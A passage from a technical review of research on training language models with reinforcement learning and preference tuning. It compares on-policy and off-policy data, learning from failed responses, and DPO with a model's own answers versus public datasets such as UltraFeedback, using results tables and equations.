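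Le Roux and colleagues varied the effective share of successes, through either the data or the baseline, and found that accuracy peaked when successes made up only 10 to 20 percent. In a later experiment with repeated rounds of sampling, they kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones. Accuracy on GSM8K reached 79.6 percent, compared with 75.4 percent for uniform sampling. Part of this gain comes from variety, because the method also stops easy problems from filling the batch with near-identical correct solutions.

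They also removed the cap on the importance ratio. Accuracy stayed about the same under default settings. But when failures made up 60 percent of the data and a separate limit on gradient size was much looser, 31 percent of the model's outputs were malformed after training, up from 12 percent before. The tapered method still improved the model under these conditions.

In one of their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter model solved problems from MATH, a dataset of high-school competition problems, and wrote four checks of each solution. The 8B model then trained on the checks, right and wrong, and its accuracy at judging solutions rose from 32.6 to 70.9 percent. Much of the gain must have come from better formatting, since the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2 to 0.9 percent. The experiment shows that training can succeed with external failures in the data, but not that they are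 as useful as the model's own, because there was no matching run on the 8B model's own bad checks.

### Giving failures less weight

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, start from the intuition that a model has less to learn from another model's failures, because it might never produce them. Their method, AsymRE, lowers the baseline slightly below the average reward, which gives more weight to successes and less to failures. It uses no importance ratio.

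The choice of baseline affects only how noisy the updates are in on-policy training, but with data from elsewhere it also changes what the model converges to. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three answers, which earn rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1 and which the data source produces with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.58, the second answer gets a total push of 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 and the best one gets only 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042. Training therefore converges on the second answer because the source produces it more often.

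Arnal and colleagues derived a formula for the final policy when the baseline $V$ is below the source's average reward $V^\mu$:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\max\big(\mu(y)(r(y) - V) - \tau,\; 0\big)}{V^\mu - V}$$

The constant $\tau$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-answer example, a baseline of 0.3 gives the best answer a probability of 0.09 and the second answer 0.91. If a developer repeatedly samples from the latest policy and trains with the same baseline, the odds of the best answer grow by a factor of 1.4 each round. With a baseline of 0.58, the probability of the best answer falls to 0 in the first round, so the developer can't sample it in any later round.

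Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama 8B on MATH, with eight responses per problem and a reward of +1 or −1. The responses came from a frozen copy of the model, which they replaced with the current version every 250 updates. All seven runs with the average reward as the baseline collapsed, while seven runs with a baseline 0.1 lower stayed stable. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 changes the weights only slightly. If three of four answers are right, each right answer's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6 and the wrong answer's from −1.5 to −1.4. Much lower baselines were also stable but tended to learn more slowly.

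These runs support the method more than they support the intuition behind it. The responses came from older copies of the same model, so Arnal and colleagues never tested another model's failures. There is also a different explanation for the stability, which follows from rewriting the update with the baseline lowered by $\delta$:

$$\big(r - (\bar r - \delta)\big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = (r - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta + \delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

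The first term on the right is the ordinary update. The second raises the probability of every response in the data with equal weight, right or wrong, so it trains the model to imitate the source. Yao and colleagues pointed this out in 2025. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, developed the idea for a version of AsymRE with an added penalty for moving away from a reference model. They interpret the imitation term as pessimism, a principle from earlier work on learning from fixed datasets. A pessimistic learner treats a response as bad when the data provide little evidence about it, and stays close to what the data cover.

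The imitation term can even reward failures. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the weights for rewards of 1 and 0. When a share $p$ of the samples is correct, lowering the baseline by $\delta$ gives each failure a weight of $-(p - \delta)$, which is positive when $p$ is below $\delta$. In Arnal and colleagues' setting, this happens only when all eight answers to a problem are wrong. Each wrong answer then gets a weight of +0.1, and training makes it slightly more likely. Reinforcing wrong answers seems counterproductive, but it keeps the policy from drifting. If the data came from a different model, the same term would pull the trained model towards the other model's habits.

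*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE on stale samples with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO, a widely used algorithm, uses the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as its baseline and, like PPO, limits how much each batch can change the model. The scores are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

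| Benchmark | GRPO | AsymRE |
|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 63.3 | 58.8 |
| AIME24 | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| AIME25 | 18.5 | 14.2 |
| MATH500 | 70.2 | 79.2 |
| Olympiad | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Minerva | 29.0 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| Average | 46.4 | 48.4 |

AsymRE scores higher on average but lower on AMC23 and both years of AIME. These are small sets of competition problems, so those differences are noisy. Arnal and colleagues had also found AsymRE faster and more accurate than GRPO on stale data, though they called for more tests. The later results suggest a modest advantage that depends on the benchmark.

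### Training on on-policy failures alone

If training on on-policy failures works as the derivation suggests, a model might improve without training on any successes. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The model wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 MATH problems, and a program marked them right or wrong. In one run they trained the model only on the right answers, and in another only on the wrong ones. The table gives Pass@$k$ in percent, for one attempt and for 256.

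| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on failures alone raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, almost as much as GRPO did with both successes and failures. It also kept the model's ability to find a solution in 256 attempts, which training on successes reduced. The differences at $k = 256$ on AIME are small, since 53.3 percent of its 30 problems is 16 and 46.7 percent is 14. The pattern on MATH is more reliable, and on a third benchmark, AMC23, the successes-only model again fell furthest at $k = 256$, from 100 to 92.5 percent.

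The gradient helps explain the difference. Training on a success raises the probability of that answer and lowers all the others, including other correct solutions, so the model's outputs become steadily less varied. Training on a failure raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities. Zhu and colleagues show that the gradient for an individual token includes the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as ordinary grammar, barely move even when they appear in a wrong answer. They also point out that once the model stops making an error, the error no longer appears in its samples, so training stops penalizing it. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, stayed close to its starting level in the failures-only run and dropped quickly in the successes-only run.

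This works only if the model already has good alternatives to fall back on. In the four-answer example, pushing down the usual failure helped because the good answer was the next most likely. If another failure had been next, it would have gained the most. Zhu and colleagues' second model, Qwen3-4B, already had the ability to do well on MATH. It can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first, and they trained it in the mode without. Training only on failures brought its MATH accuracy to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it reaches in reasoning mode. Training only on successes failed to bring out this ability and made the MATH results worse. Zhu and colleagues limit their recommendation to models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen family.

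Their favoured mixture, which gives successes a tenth of the usual weight, seems to contradict AsymRE, which gives failures less weight. Le Roux and colleagues help to reconcile the two, because they also found that failures should dominate, even with stale data, but only after they tapered the push against failures that had become unlikely. AsymRE has no taper, so it has to limit the effect of failures in some other way. A heavy emphasis on failures can therefore work if the push against them fades as they become rare, which happens automatically with on-policy sampling.

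Zhu and colleagues did not train on another model's failures. A companion experiment would keep the prompts, the number of wrong answers and the loss the same, but use wrong answers from a different model. The derivation predicts that such a run would do worse without a taper, and perhaps collapse.

### What off-policy training needs in order to work

It is still unsettled whether reinforcement learning should avoid old samples or samples from another model. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) argues that language models can learn to reason from off-policy data, and several of the methods above improve models using old samples. These methods all limit how strongly training can keep lowering the probability of a failed response.

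Yao and colleagues tested which part of GRPO provides that limit. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with responses from older versions of the model. REINFORCE without any limit collapsed, while GRPO did nearly as well without its importance ratios as with them. GRPO's stability came from clipping, which stops training from lowering the probability of a token in a failure once that probability has fallen below a set fraction of its value at sampling time, usually 80 percent. Lowering the limit to 40 percent, and loosening the matching limit for successes, made training faster and kept it stable, except when all the data came from the initial model. Discarding some of the failures also worked well.

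Clipping and tapering both reduce the push on failures that have become unlikely, clipping abruptly and tapering gradually. Clipping slowed PPO's progress in the experiments of Le Roux and colleagues, and it could do more harm when the failures come from a different model. At the tokens where the two models disagree most, the trained model's probability may be below the limit from the start, so clipping would discard the part of the failure that was new to that model.

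Both rules also require the probability that the source would produce each response. Developers can record this for older versions of their own model, but they often can't get it for another company's model, and no such probability exists for a schoolchild's answer. *ASymPO* (2026) examines training without this information. In GRPO, the weights on successes and failures add up to zero, which should balance the upward and downward pushes. But each weight multiplies the response's log-probability under the current policy, so when successes and failures differ in likelihood, the pushes no longer balance and training becomes unstable.

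Cao and colleagues approached the problem mathematically, without experiments. They asked which updates would leave the best possible policy unchanged once training had reached it. Within a broad class of methods they found only two options. One is to weight each complete response by its full importance ratio. That ratio is a product over all the tokens, and its variance typically grows exponentially with length, so it is impractical for long answers. The other is to penalise departure from a reference model and to use the average penalised reward as the baseline. At the best policy $\pi^*$, the quantity

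$$R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

is the same for every response $y$, so no response gets any push, whoever wrote it. In the four-answer example, with rewards of +1 and −1, $\beta = 1$ and the starting model as reference, the good answer ends at 0.76. The external failure ends at 0.0003. If its probability fell any further, the push would reverse and raise it again. With plain REINFORCE the same failure would go on falling, and the good answer could fall with it.

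Where the data come from still affects whether training reaches that policy. Cao and colleagues' guarantee for this method requires data that cover the responses of every policy the training might produce. Adding AsymRE's shift to the baseline weakens this requirement. The trained policy should then do nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, and the guarantee loosens as coverage gets worse. Another model's failures may leave out most of what the trained model writes, including its usual mistakes, and neither the penalty nor the shifted baseline can supply the missing examples.

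## Preference tuning on a model's own answers or on a public dataset

A developer can take the answer pairs for preference tuning from a public dataset such as UltraFeedback, which contains about 64,000 prompts with answers from many models. The developer can instead sample both answers from the model being trained and use a reward model to pick the better one. The two methods differ in their chosen answers as well as their rejected ones, so none of the comparisons below isolates the effect of the failures.

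### Fresh samples and the negative gradient

Many methods that sample fresh answers also train the model to make the bad ones less likely, so the effects of these two steps are easy to confuse. Tajwar and colleagues separated the effects by comparing methods that use one step, both or neither.

| | Pushes bad answers down | Only raises good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the current policy | REINFORCE, PPO, on-policy DPO | Best-of-N on fresh samples |
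| Uses a fixed dataset | DPO | Supervised training on chosen answers |

Best-of-N training samples several answers and raises the probability of the best one.

The first experiments used a toy problem in which a response is a string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The experimenters knew the reward exactly, so labelling errors could not affect the outcome. The reference model rarely produced the best responses in one version of the problem, while in the other they were close to its usual output. All runs drew the same total number of samples, but some drew small batches often and others drew large batches rarely, so they trained on staler samples. Frequent sampling worked better in both versions, but staleness did much less harm when the best responses were already likely. On a fixed dataset, best-of-N training did worse than contrastive training, the family of methods that includes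 DPO, but adding a penalty on bad responses closed most of the gap.

Tajwar and colleagues then trained language models with a reward that depended only on length. When the goal was the shortest possible answer, which the reference model seldom wrote, PPO improved faster with batches of 64 responses than with batches of 256. When the goal was the dataset's average length, fresher samples made almost no difference. In a third test, they cut most responses in the preference data short so that the data no longer resembled the reference model's output, and the advantage of fresh samples grew. DPO, which uses a negative gradient, clearly beat supervised training on the chosen answers in the two tests with distant goals and tied with it in the test with a nearby one. On-policy DPO, which combines fresh samples with a negative gradient, did best when the goal was distant.

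More realistic data gave similar results. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on instruction-following prompts earned higher rewards when its samples came from a more recent version of itself. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback improved much more with DPO than with supervised training on the chosen answers.

Fresh sampling and a negative gradient help most when good answers are unlikely under the reference model, and a developer may need neither when good answers are already likely. Tajwar and colleagues expect good answers to be unlikely in many cases, because human judges tend to prefer longer answers than models usually write. However, their sampling experiments mostly varied the age of the model's own answers, so they provide much less evidence about answers from other models. Staleness also affected both the chosen and the rejected answers.

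### Committing to one good answer

Tajwar and colleagues explain both ingredients by a distinction between mode-covering and mode-seeking training. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, and a bad one, C. The model's probabilities $p$ are 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65, and the best policy's probabilities $q$ are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. KL divergence can measure the distance between them in two directions:

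$$\text{forward: } \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Forward KL weights each answer by its probability under the target, so it is large if the model gives any good answer too little probability. Reverse KL weights each answer by the model's own probability, so it penalises missing a good answer less than often giving a bad one. Supervised training on good answers from a fixed dataset minimises forward KL. On-policy reinforcement learning minimises a form of reverse KL, because it averages over the model's own samples.

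If each answer has its own logit, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of answer $i$ by

$$\eta\,(q_i - p_i) \quad\text{(forward)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \eta\,p_i\Big[\log\frac{q_i}{p_i} + \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big] \quad\text{(reverse)}$$

The table applies these rules to the example for three steps of size 1.

| Answer | Start | Target | After three forward steps | After three reverse steps |
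|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good, fairly likely) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| B (good, unlikely) | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| C (bad) | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

Forward KL is mode-covering and spreads probability to B because B is far below its target. Reverse KL is mode-seeking. It relies on A, which the model already gives fairly often, and removes the bad answer a little faster. Both would eventually reach the target, but developers often stop training well before that.

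DPO on a fixed dataset is also mode-seeking, because the squeezing effect shifts probability toward the answer the model already favours. This can be useful here if that answer is good.

DPO had different effects in Tajwar and colleagues' two larger experiments. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it made both chosen and rejected answers less likely. In the 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, it made chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, even though other models had written both. They suggest that UltraFeedback pairs are easier to tell apart, since a GPT-4 answer may be paired with one from the weaker GPT-3.5, and that the larger model had enough capacity to separate them. Remoteness may also help explain the difference. The larger model had already trained on GPT-3.5's answers to other prompts, so UltraFeedback's answers may not have been very unlikely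 for it.

### What the online advantage does not come from

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training in a controlled experiment, then tested possible reasons for the difference. Their policies had 770 million parameters, and the four tasks covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. A preference model with 11 billion parameters labelled the public datasets in place of human judges. The offline policies trained directly on those labelled pairs. The online policies generated their own pairs, and a smaller preference model, trained on the same labelled data, labelled them.

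Both groups used IPO, a loss related to DPO that pulls the margin between the two answers towards a fixed value. The online policies did better on all four tasks, both at equal distance from the starting model and at their peak, even though the offline policies had the advantages of labels directly from the final judge and a search over training settings. The gap was widest on summarisation and helpfulness.

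To test whether variety explains the gap, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because each pair arrives when the new policy is in the same state as the policy that produced it. In random order, the new policy trains on the same prompts, answers and labels, but the pairs no longer match its current state. Shuffling removed most of the online advantage on three of the four tasks, leaving results little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, general chat, the shuffled data came close to the online result. Mild shuffling did no harm, so the samples need not come from exactly the current policy.

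This experiment is good evidence that timing matters, because it leaves every chosen and rejected answer unchanged. It doesn't show whether the chosen answers, the rejected answers or both need to be recent.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether poor answers in the data limit offline training. They sampled both answers in each pair from the high-performing final online policy and had the large preference model label them. A new policy trained offline on these pairs improved only slightly over its starting point. Good answers from another policy were therefore not enough, though two good answers to the same prompt may differ too little for the new policy to learn much from them. Pairing good answers with worse ones would have shown more about the effect of good chosen answers.

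A third explanation is that online training benefits from a more accurate judge. The separate preference models were more accurate than policies of the same size used as judges. But among the offline policies, those that were better at telling chosen from rejected answers did not write better answers. Online policies wrote the best answers but judged answers in the original dataset correctly less than half the time. A policy can apparently learn to rank a fixed set of answers without learning to avoid its own bad ones.

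Online training also kept its advantage with larger policies and with a loss that did not contrast two answers. Offline training improved when it used pairs close to what the starting policy would write, which imitates the early part of an online run. Tang and colleagues caution that they did not use state-of-the-art models. A model with different strengths might benefit less from its own answers, and later experiments found some models that did.

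### When a public dataset works better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* that the best source of answers depends on the model and its earlier training. They ran two rounds of DPO on each model. In each round they used either UltraFeedback's answers or two answers that the current model wrote to the same prompts. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled all the pairs, so the labels came from the same source whichever answers were used.

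The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts. They estimate how often a GPT-4-based judge prefers the model's answer to a GPT-4 answer, after a correction for length.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| UltraFeedback | None | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
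| Own answers | None | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Own answers | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| Own answers | UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| Own answers | Own answers | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

Llama, which had already gone through preference training, gained more from its own answers every time. Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B always did better with UltraFeedback, though many of their differences are only a point or two and could be noise.

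Zephyr gained most by training first on UltraFeedback, which contains other models' answers, and then on its own answers. In the first round, UltraFeedback raised its score by 12.7 points, while training on its own answers raised it by 5.6. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on the dataset added 3.0 points, while a round on its own answers added 12.5.

The quality of the chosen answers may explain much of this. If a weak model writes two poor answers, the better one is still poor, and DPO has no good answer to make more likely. UltraFeedback can supply an answer from a much stronger model. Style may matter as well. Zephyr's answers were very short at first, and their average length more than doubled after one round on UltraFeedback. When asked to fill in the missing word in "She was wearing a ____ dress", it originally answered only "Red". After two rounds on UltraFeedback,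 it gave a numbered list of ten options. The length correction reduces the reward for such changes but may not remove it, especially if the judge also favors lists and explanations.

The results for these models therefore do not show that Zephyr learned more from outside failures in its first round, because the outside chosen answers could account for the whole difference.

### Diverse pairs first, good answers later

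Sun and colleagues explain the results by dividing training into two stages. At first, the model knows little about the judge's preferences and needs diverse pairs to introduce it to them. Once it can write fairly good answers, it benefits more from high-quality pairs, which its own samples can then provide.

They tested this on Zephyr with a third set of pairs from Llama. Llama's answers are less diverse than UltraFeedback's but better. With a GPT-4-based judge and the length correction, a randomly selected Llama answer beat UltraFeedback's chosen answer 58.8 percent of the time.

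| Source of the pairs | Zephyr's gain in round 1 | Zephyr's gain in round 2, after UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 12.7 | 3.0 |
| Llama's answers | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr's own answers | 5.6 | 12.5 |

In the first round, Llama's answers helped no more than Zephyr's own, so UltraFeedback's success cannot be due to its answers being external or better. Diversity could still explain it, but Sun and colleagues use an unusual measure, calling a pair diverse when the model gives the two answers very different log-probabilities. A large difference might also mean that the answers differ strongly in style or quality and are easy to tell apart. The first stage may therefore require clear contrasts more than a wide range of answers.

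The second-round result fits the claim about quality, since Llama's answers helped more than UltraFeedback's. But the second round on UltraFeedback repeated data Zephyr had just been trained on, while Llama's answers were new to it, so some of the 5.6-point difference may come from novelty.

In that round, Zephyr scored another 4 points higher when trained on its own answers than on Llama's. Answer quality is unlikely to be the reason, because Llama scored higher on the benchmark than Zephyr did at that point, 24.6 against 20.8. This is some of the better evidence here that training on a model's own pairs has an advantage. But the gap depends on the length correction. Without it, the two runs scored almost the same, 37.0 percent with Llama's answers and 36.9 percent with Zephyr's.

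Sun and colleagues decide which stage a model is in by using PairRM to compare two of the model's own answers with the two dataset answers to each of 2,000 prompts. If the model's answers win more than half the comparisons, the researchers recommend using those answers for the next round. Before training, Llama's own answers won 62 percent of the comparisons, Zephyr's 40 percent, Qwen's 35 percent and Phi-2's 23 percent. The rule picked the better source in 11 of the 12 choices in the table of two-round results. Generating and comparing the answers takes about 3 percent of the compute of one pass of DPO training.

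After Zephyr had trained for one round on its own answers, PairRM preferred its answers to UltraFeedback's in 58 percent of comparisons, but training on UltraFeedback still produced the larger gain. This was the only case in which PairRM's preference predicted the wrong dataset. A GPT-4-based judge preferred Zephyr's answers only 46 percent of the time, so Zephyr may have learned features that PairRM rewards and the other judge does not. Training on a model's own answers can amplify the labeller's errors because the same labeller chooses the winner each time.

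The rule depends only on which source writes better answers according to the labeller. Because it needs no measure of diversity, it is a practical guide but weak support for the two-stage account. The account also predicts results less well with a different loss. When Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with SLiC-HF, another method for training on preference pairs, most results followed the same pattern. But after a round on UltraFeedback, training Llama on its own answers lowered its score from 28.9 to 12.7, even though those answers were the better choice under the rule. They did not establish the cause, and no such collapse occurred with DPO.

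### Answers from a smaller model

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) compared training a model on its own answers with training it on another model's, in seven European languages. They trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on 20,000 prompts per language. For each prompt, the model wrote 64 answers and a reward model scored them. They used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and the answer closest to two standard deviations below the average score as the rejected one. Earlier research had found this more useful than rejecting the worst answer. They then repeated the procedure with answers from aya-3B, a smaller model.

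Besides DPO, the researchers tried supervised training on the best answers alone, which helps separate the effect of the preferred answers from that of the rejected ones. The table shows the change in EuroLLM-9B's average benchmark score after joint training on all seven languages.

| Language tested | Best own answers only | Best aya-3B answers only | DPO on own pairs | DPO on aya-3B pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
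| Danish | +1.3 | −6.3 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| German | −0.9 | −3.4 | +1.2 | +0.5 |
| English | +0.2 | −6.0 | +0.3 | −0.4 |
| Spanish | −2.1 | −6.4 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| French | −2.7 | −7.5 | +0.8 | +0.1 |
| Italian | +5.0 | −7.4 | −1.3 | −0.1 |
| Dutch | −0.9 | −10.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Average | 0.0 | −6.8 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains require the model's own data, and that the origin of the answers matters more than their quality. The DPO results support this only weakly. The model's own pairs did better in five of the seven languages, but the average difference is about 0.2 points. When the model was trained on one language at a time, Italian gained 3.6 points with the model's own pairs and lost 0.5 with aya-3B's, but in joint training Italian did better with aya-3B's pairs. The Italian score averages only three test datasets, so a single dataset can change it a lot.

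The source mattered much more when the model trained on good answers alone. EuroLLM-9B's best answers left the model's average score unchanged, while aya-3B's best answers lowered it by 6.8 points. The supervised runs used a learning rate 40 times higher than DPO did, which probably made the drop larger. Still, the source had a large effect without any rejected answers, so when a developer replaces whole pairs and the result changes, the chosen answers could plausibly be the cause.

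The experiment can't separate the effect of the answers' origin from that of their quality either, because the outside answers came from a model a third the size. Those answers may also have been less varied. In the main experiments, aya-3B sampled at a temperature of 0.1 and EuroLLM-9B at 0.7, and a lower temperature makes sampling less random. If the outside answers came from those runs, aya-3B's 64 attempts at a prompt would often have been nearly identical, leaving little contrast between the chosen and rejected answers. A useful companion test would train the smaller model on the larger one's answers, with both models sampling at the same temperature.

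Zhang and colleagues also compared sampling answers once before training with sampling them throughout. On Danish tasks, pairs collected once raised the score by about 0.6 points, while continuous sampling left it within 0.2 points of its starting value and was less stable. Tang and colleagues found the opposite. Zhang and colleagues suspect that continuous sampling amplified the reward model's errors. They treat the result as suggestive because they tested only one language and the continuous runs drew 16 answers per prompt instead of 64.

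### Coverage and information

DPO compares the two answers in each training pair and places no direct limit on anything else. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that many different policies can therefore have the same lowest loss. This is a mathematical reason to expect problems when a policy trains only on a fixed set of pairs.

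Suppose the dataset compares answers A and B but never includes a third answer, C. The reference model assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10.

| Policy | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | Reverse KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 4 | 1.77 |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's, so it is identical for both policies. If C is a bad answer, the second policy performs very badly, because it answers C nine times in ten. Anyone who sampled from it would notice this at once.

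Kim and colleagues also derive how one DPO step changes an answer's log-probability. The change is proportional to how often the answer appears in the data, multiplied by the difference between how often it wins and how often the model's current probabilities imply that it wins. DPO therefore doesn't directly correct a mistake that the model makes constantly but the dataset omits. Training can still affect answers outside the data. When they trained on a single pair, an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely.

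Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turn the problem into a formal difference between online and offline training. They consider the case in which the reference model wrote the dataset's answers. *Global coverage* requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every policy $\pi$, prompt $x$ and response $y$. No policy may make any answer more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does. *Local coverage* requires this only of policies within a certain reverse KL of the reference model.

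Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee convergence to the best policy, while online reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs only local coverage. The penalty is an average over the policy's own samples, so online training can measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model and keep it close. DPO is derived from the same penalised objective, but training on a fixed dataset doesn't compute the penalty on new samples from the policy. In the example, online training would penalise the second policy heavily.

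The two requirements differ greatly because a language model has an enormous number of possible answers, most with tiny probabilities. A constant that covers all of them may be too large to be useful. The local constant can also be large. Song and colleagues show that even a policy with a small average KL can make a rare answer vastly more likely than before, so they have to assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

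There is a serious objection to giving fresh samples too much credit, since a reward model's labels add no new human opinion. If $Z$ stands for what people want, $\mathcal{D}$ for their recorded judgements and $L$ for the new labels from a reward model trained on those judgements, then

$$I(Z; L) \le I(Z; \mathcal{D})$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The inequality holds because the new labels depend on people's wishes only through the recorded judgements. Fitting the reward model may even lose some of the information.

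Tang and colleagues make the same point when they explain why their result was not obvious. Their online policies had no judgements beyond those in the offline dataset, yet performed better. The advantage must therefore come from how training uses the available information. A reward model may learn to recognise a good answer more easily than a policy learns to write one, and its labels can then guide the policy on the answers it currently gives. The policy's samples also show which mistakes it makes and how far it has drifted. The coverage results depend on this information about the policy, so they don't conflict with the inequality.

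The objection applies less to the experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Their labellers had learned from preference data outside the experiments, so new labels could pass some of that knowledge to the policy. The objection does not apply when a program checks each answer to a mathematics problem, because each check provides new evidence about that answer.

Song and colleagues used the coverage argument to design HyPO, a compromise that takes both chosen and rejected answers from a fixed dataset, as DPO does, and uses fresh samples from the policy only to estimate the KL penalty. On a summarisation task, HyPO won more comparisons judged by GPT-4 than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. It also did better on general chat benchmarks. The fresh samples had no labels, so the model benefited from its own answers without training on any of them as failures.

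## Changing only the rejected response

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) held one response in each preference pair fixed and varied the other to separate the effects of the chosen and rejected responses. They conclude that the chosen response largely determines the outcome and the rejected response matters much less. However, most of their experiments vary how bad the rejected response is, not where it came from.

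### Five grades of answer

The researchers trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. The prompts came from two public collections, UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts) and Open Assistant 2 (4,603). A reward model scored the available answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept five, graded best, high, medium, low and worst. They then ran DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ on different combinations of grades. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the model scored 12.7 before DPO.

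| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

On UltraFeedback, improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points. Worsening the rejected response from high to worst raised it by only 2.9, although this was the larger change on the reward model's scale. The gap was largest on AlpacaEval. The average gains across all five benchmarks in the experiment were 4.4 and 2.3 points. The other four benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions.

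Improving the chosen response also widens the reward gap between it and the rejected response, so Pan and colleagues tested the gap separately. When they kept the chosen responses the same, widening the average gap from 1.9 to 3.5 reward units raised the win rate from 31.6 to 33.0. In a second comparison, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4 to 29.2. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly the same raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points.

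These results are good evidence that making a rejected response worse has little effect once the chosen one is good. They provide little evidence about whether it matters where the rejected responses come from, because every run used ones from outside the trained model.

### Adding some of the model's own answers

In a separate experiment, the trained model's starting checkpoint wrote eight answers to each of a sample of UltraFeedback prompts, and the reward model picked the best one for the pair. When these pairs made up 10 percent of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and accuracy on grade-school math rose from 80.8 to 82.2 percent, but the truthfulness score fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Raising the share to 20 percent brought no further gain.

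The 4.9-point gain in win rate is larger than the 2.9-point difference across the whole range of rejected-response quality, even though nine tenths of the pairs stayed the same. Taken at face value, this suggests that the source of a rejected response matters more than its quality. But the chosen responses may have changed too. Pan and colleagues describe the new answers as rejected responses and state that the mixtures share the same chosen ones, yet their published algorithm makes a new answer the chosen response whenever it scores higher than the old chosen response, which then becomes the rejected one. If they ran the algorithm as printed, some of the gain may come from better chosen responses.

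The gain was smaller when the chosen responses were worse. The win rate rose from 25.8 to 27.7, but the baseline's scores match the run with low-grade chosen responses, while the mixtures used medium-grade ones. The gain over the medium-grade run in the table is only one point. Pan and colleagues conclude that a model's own answers can amplify the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for poor ones.

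### The policy that minimises the DPO loss

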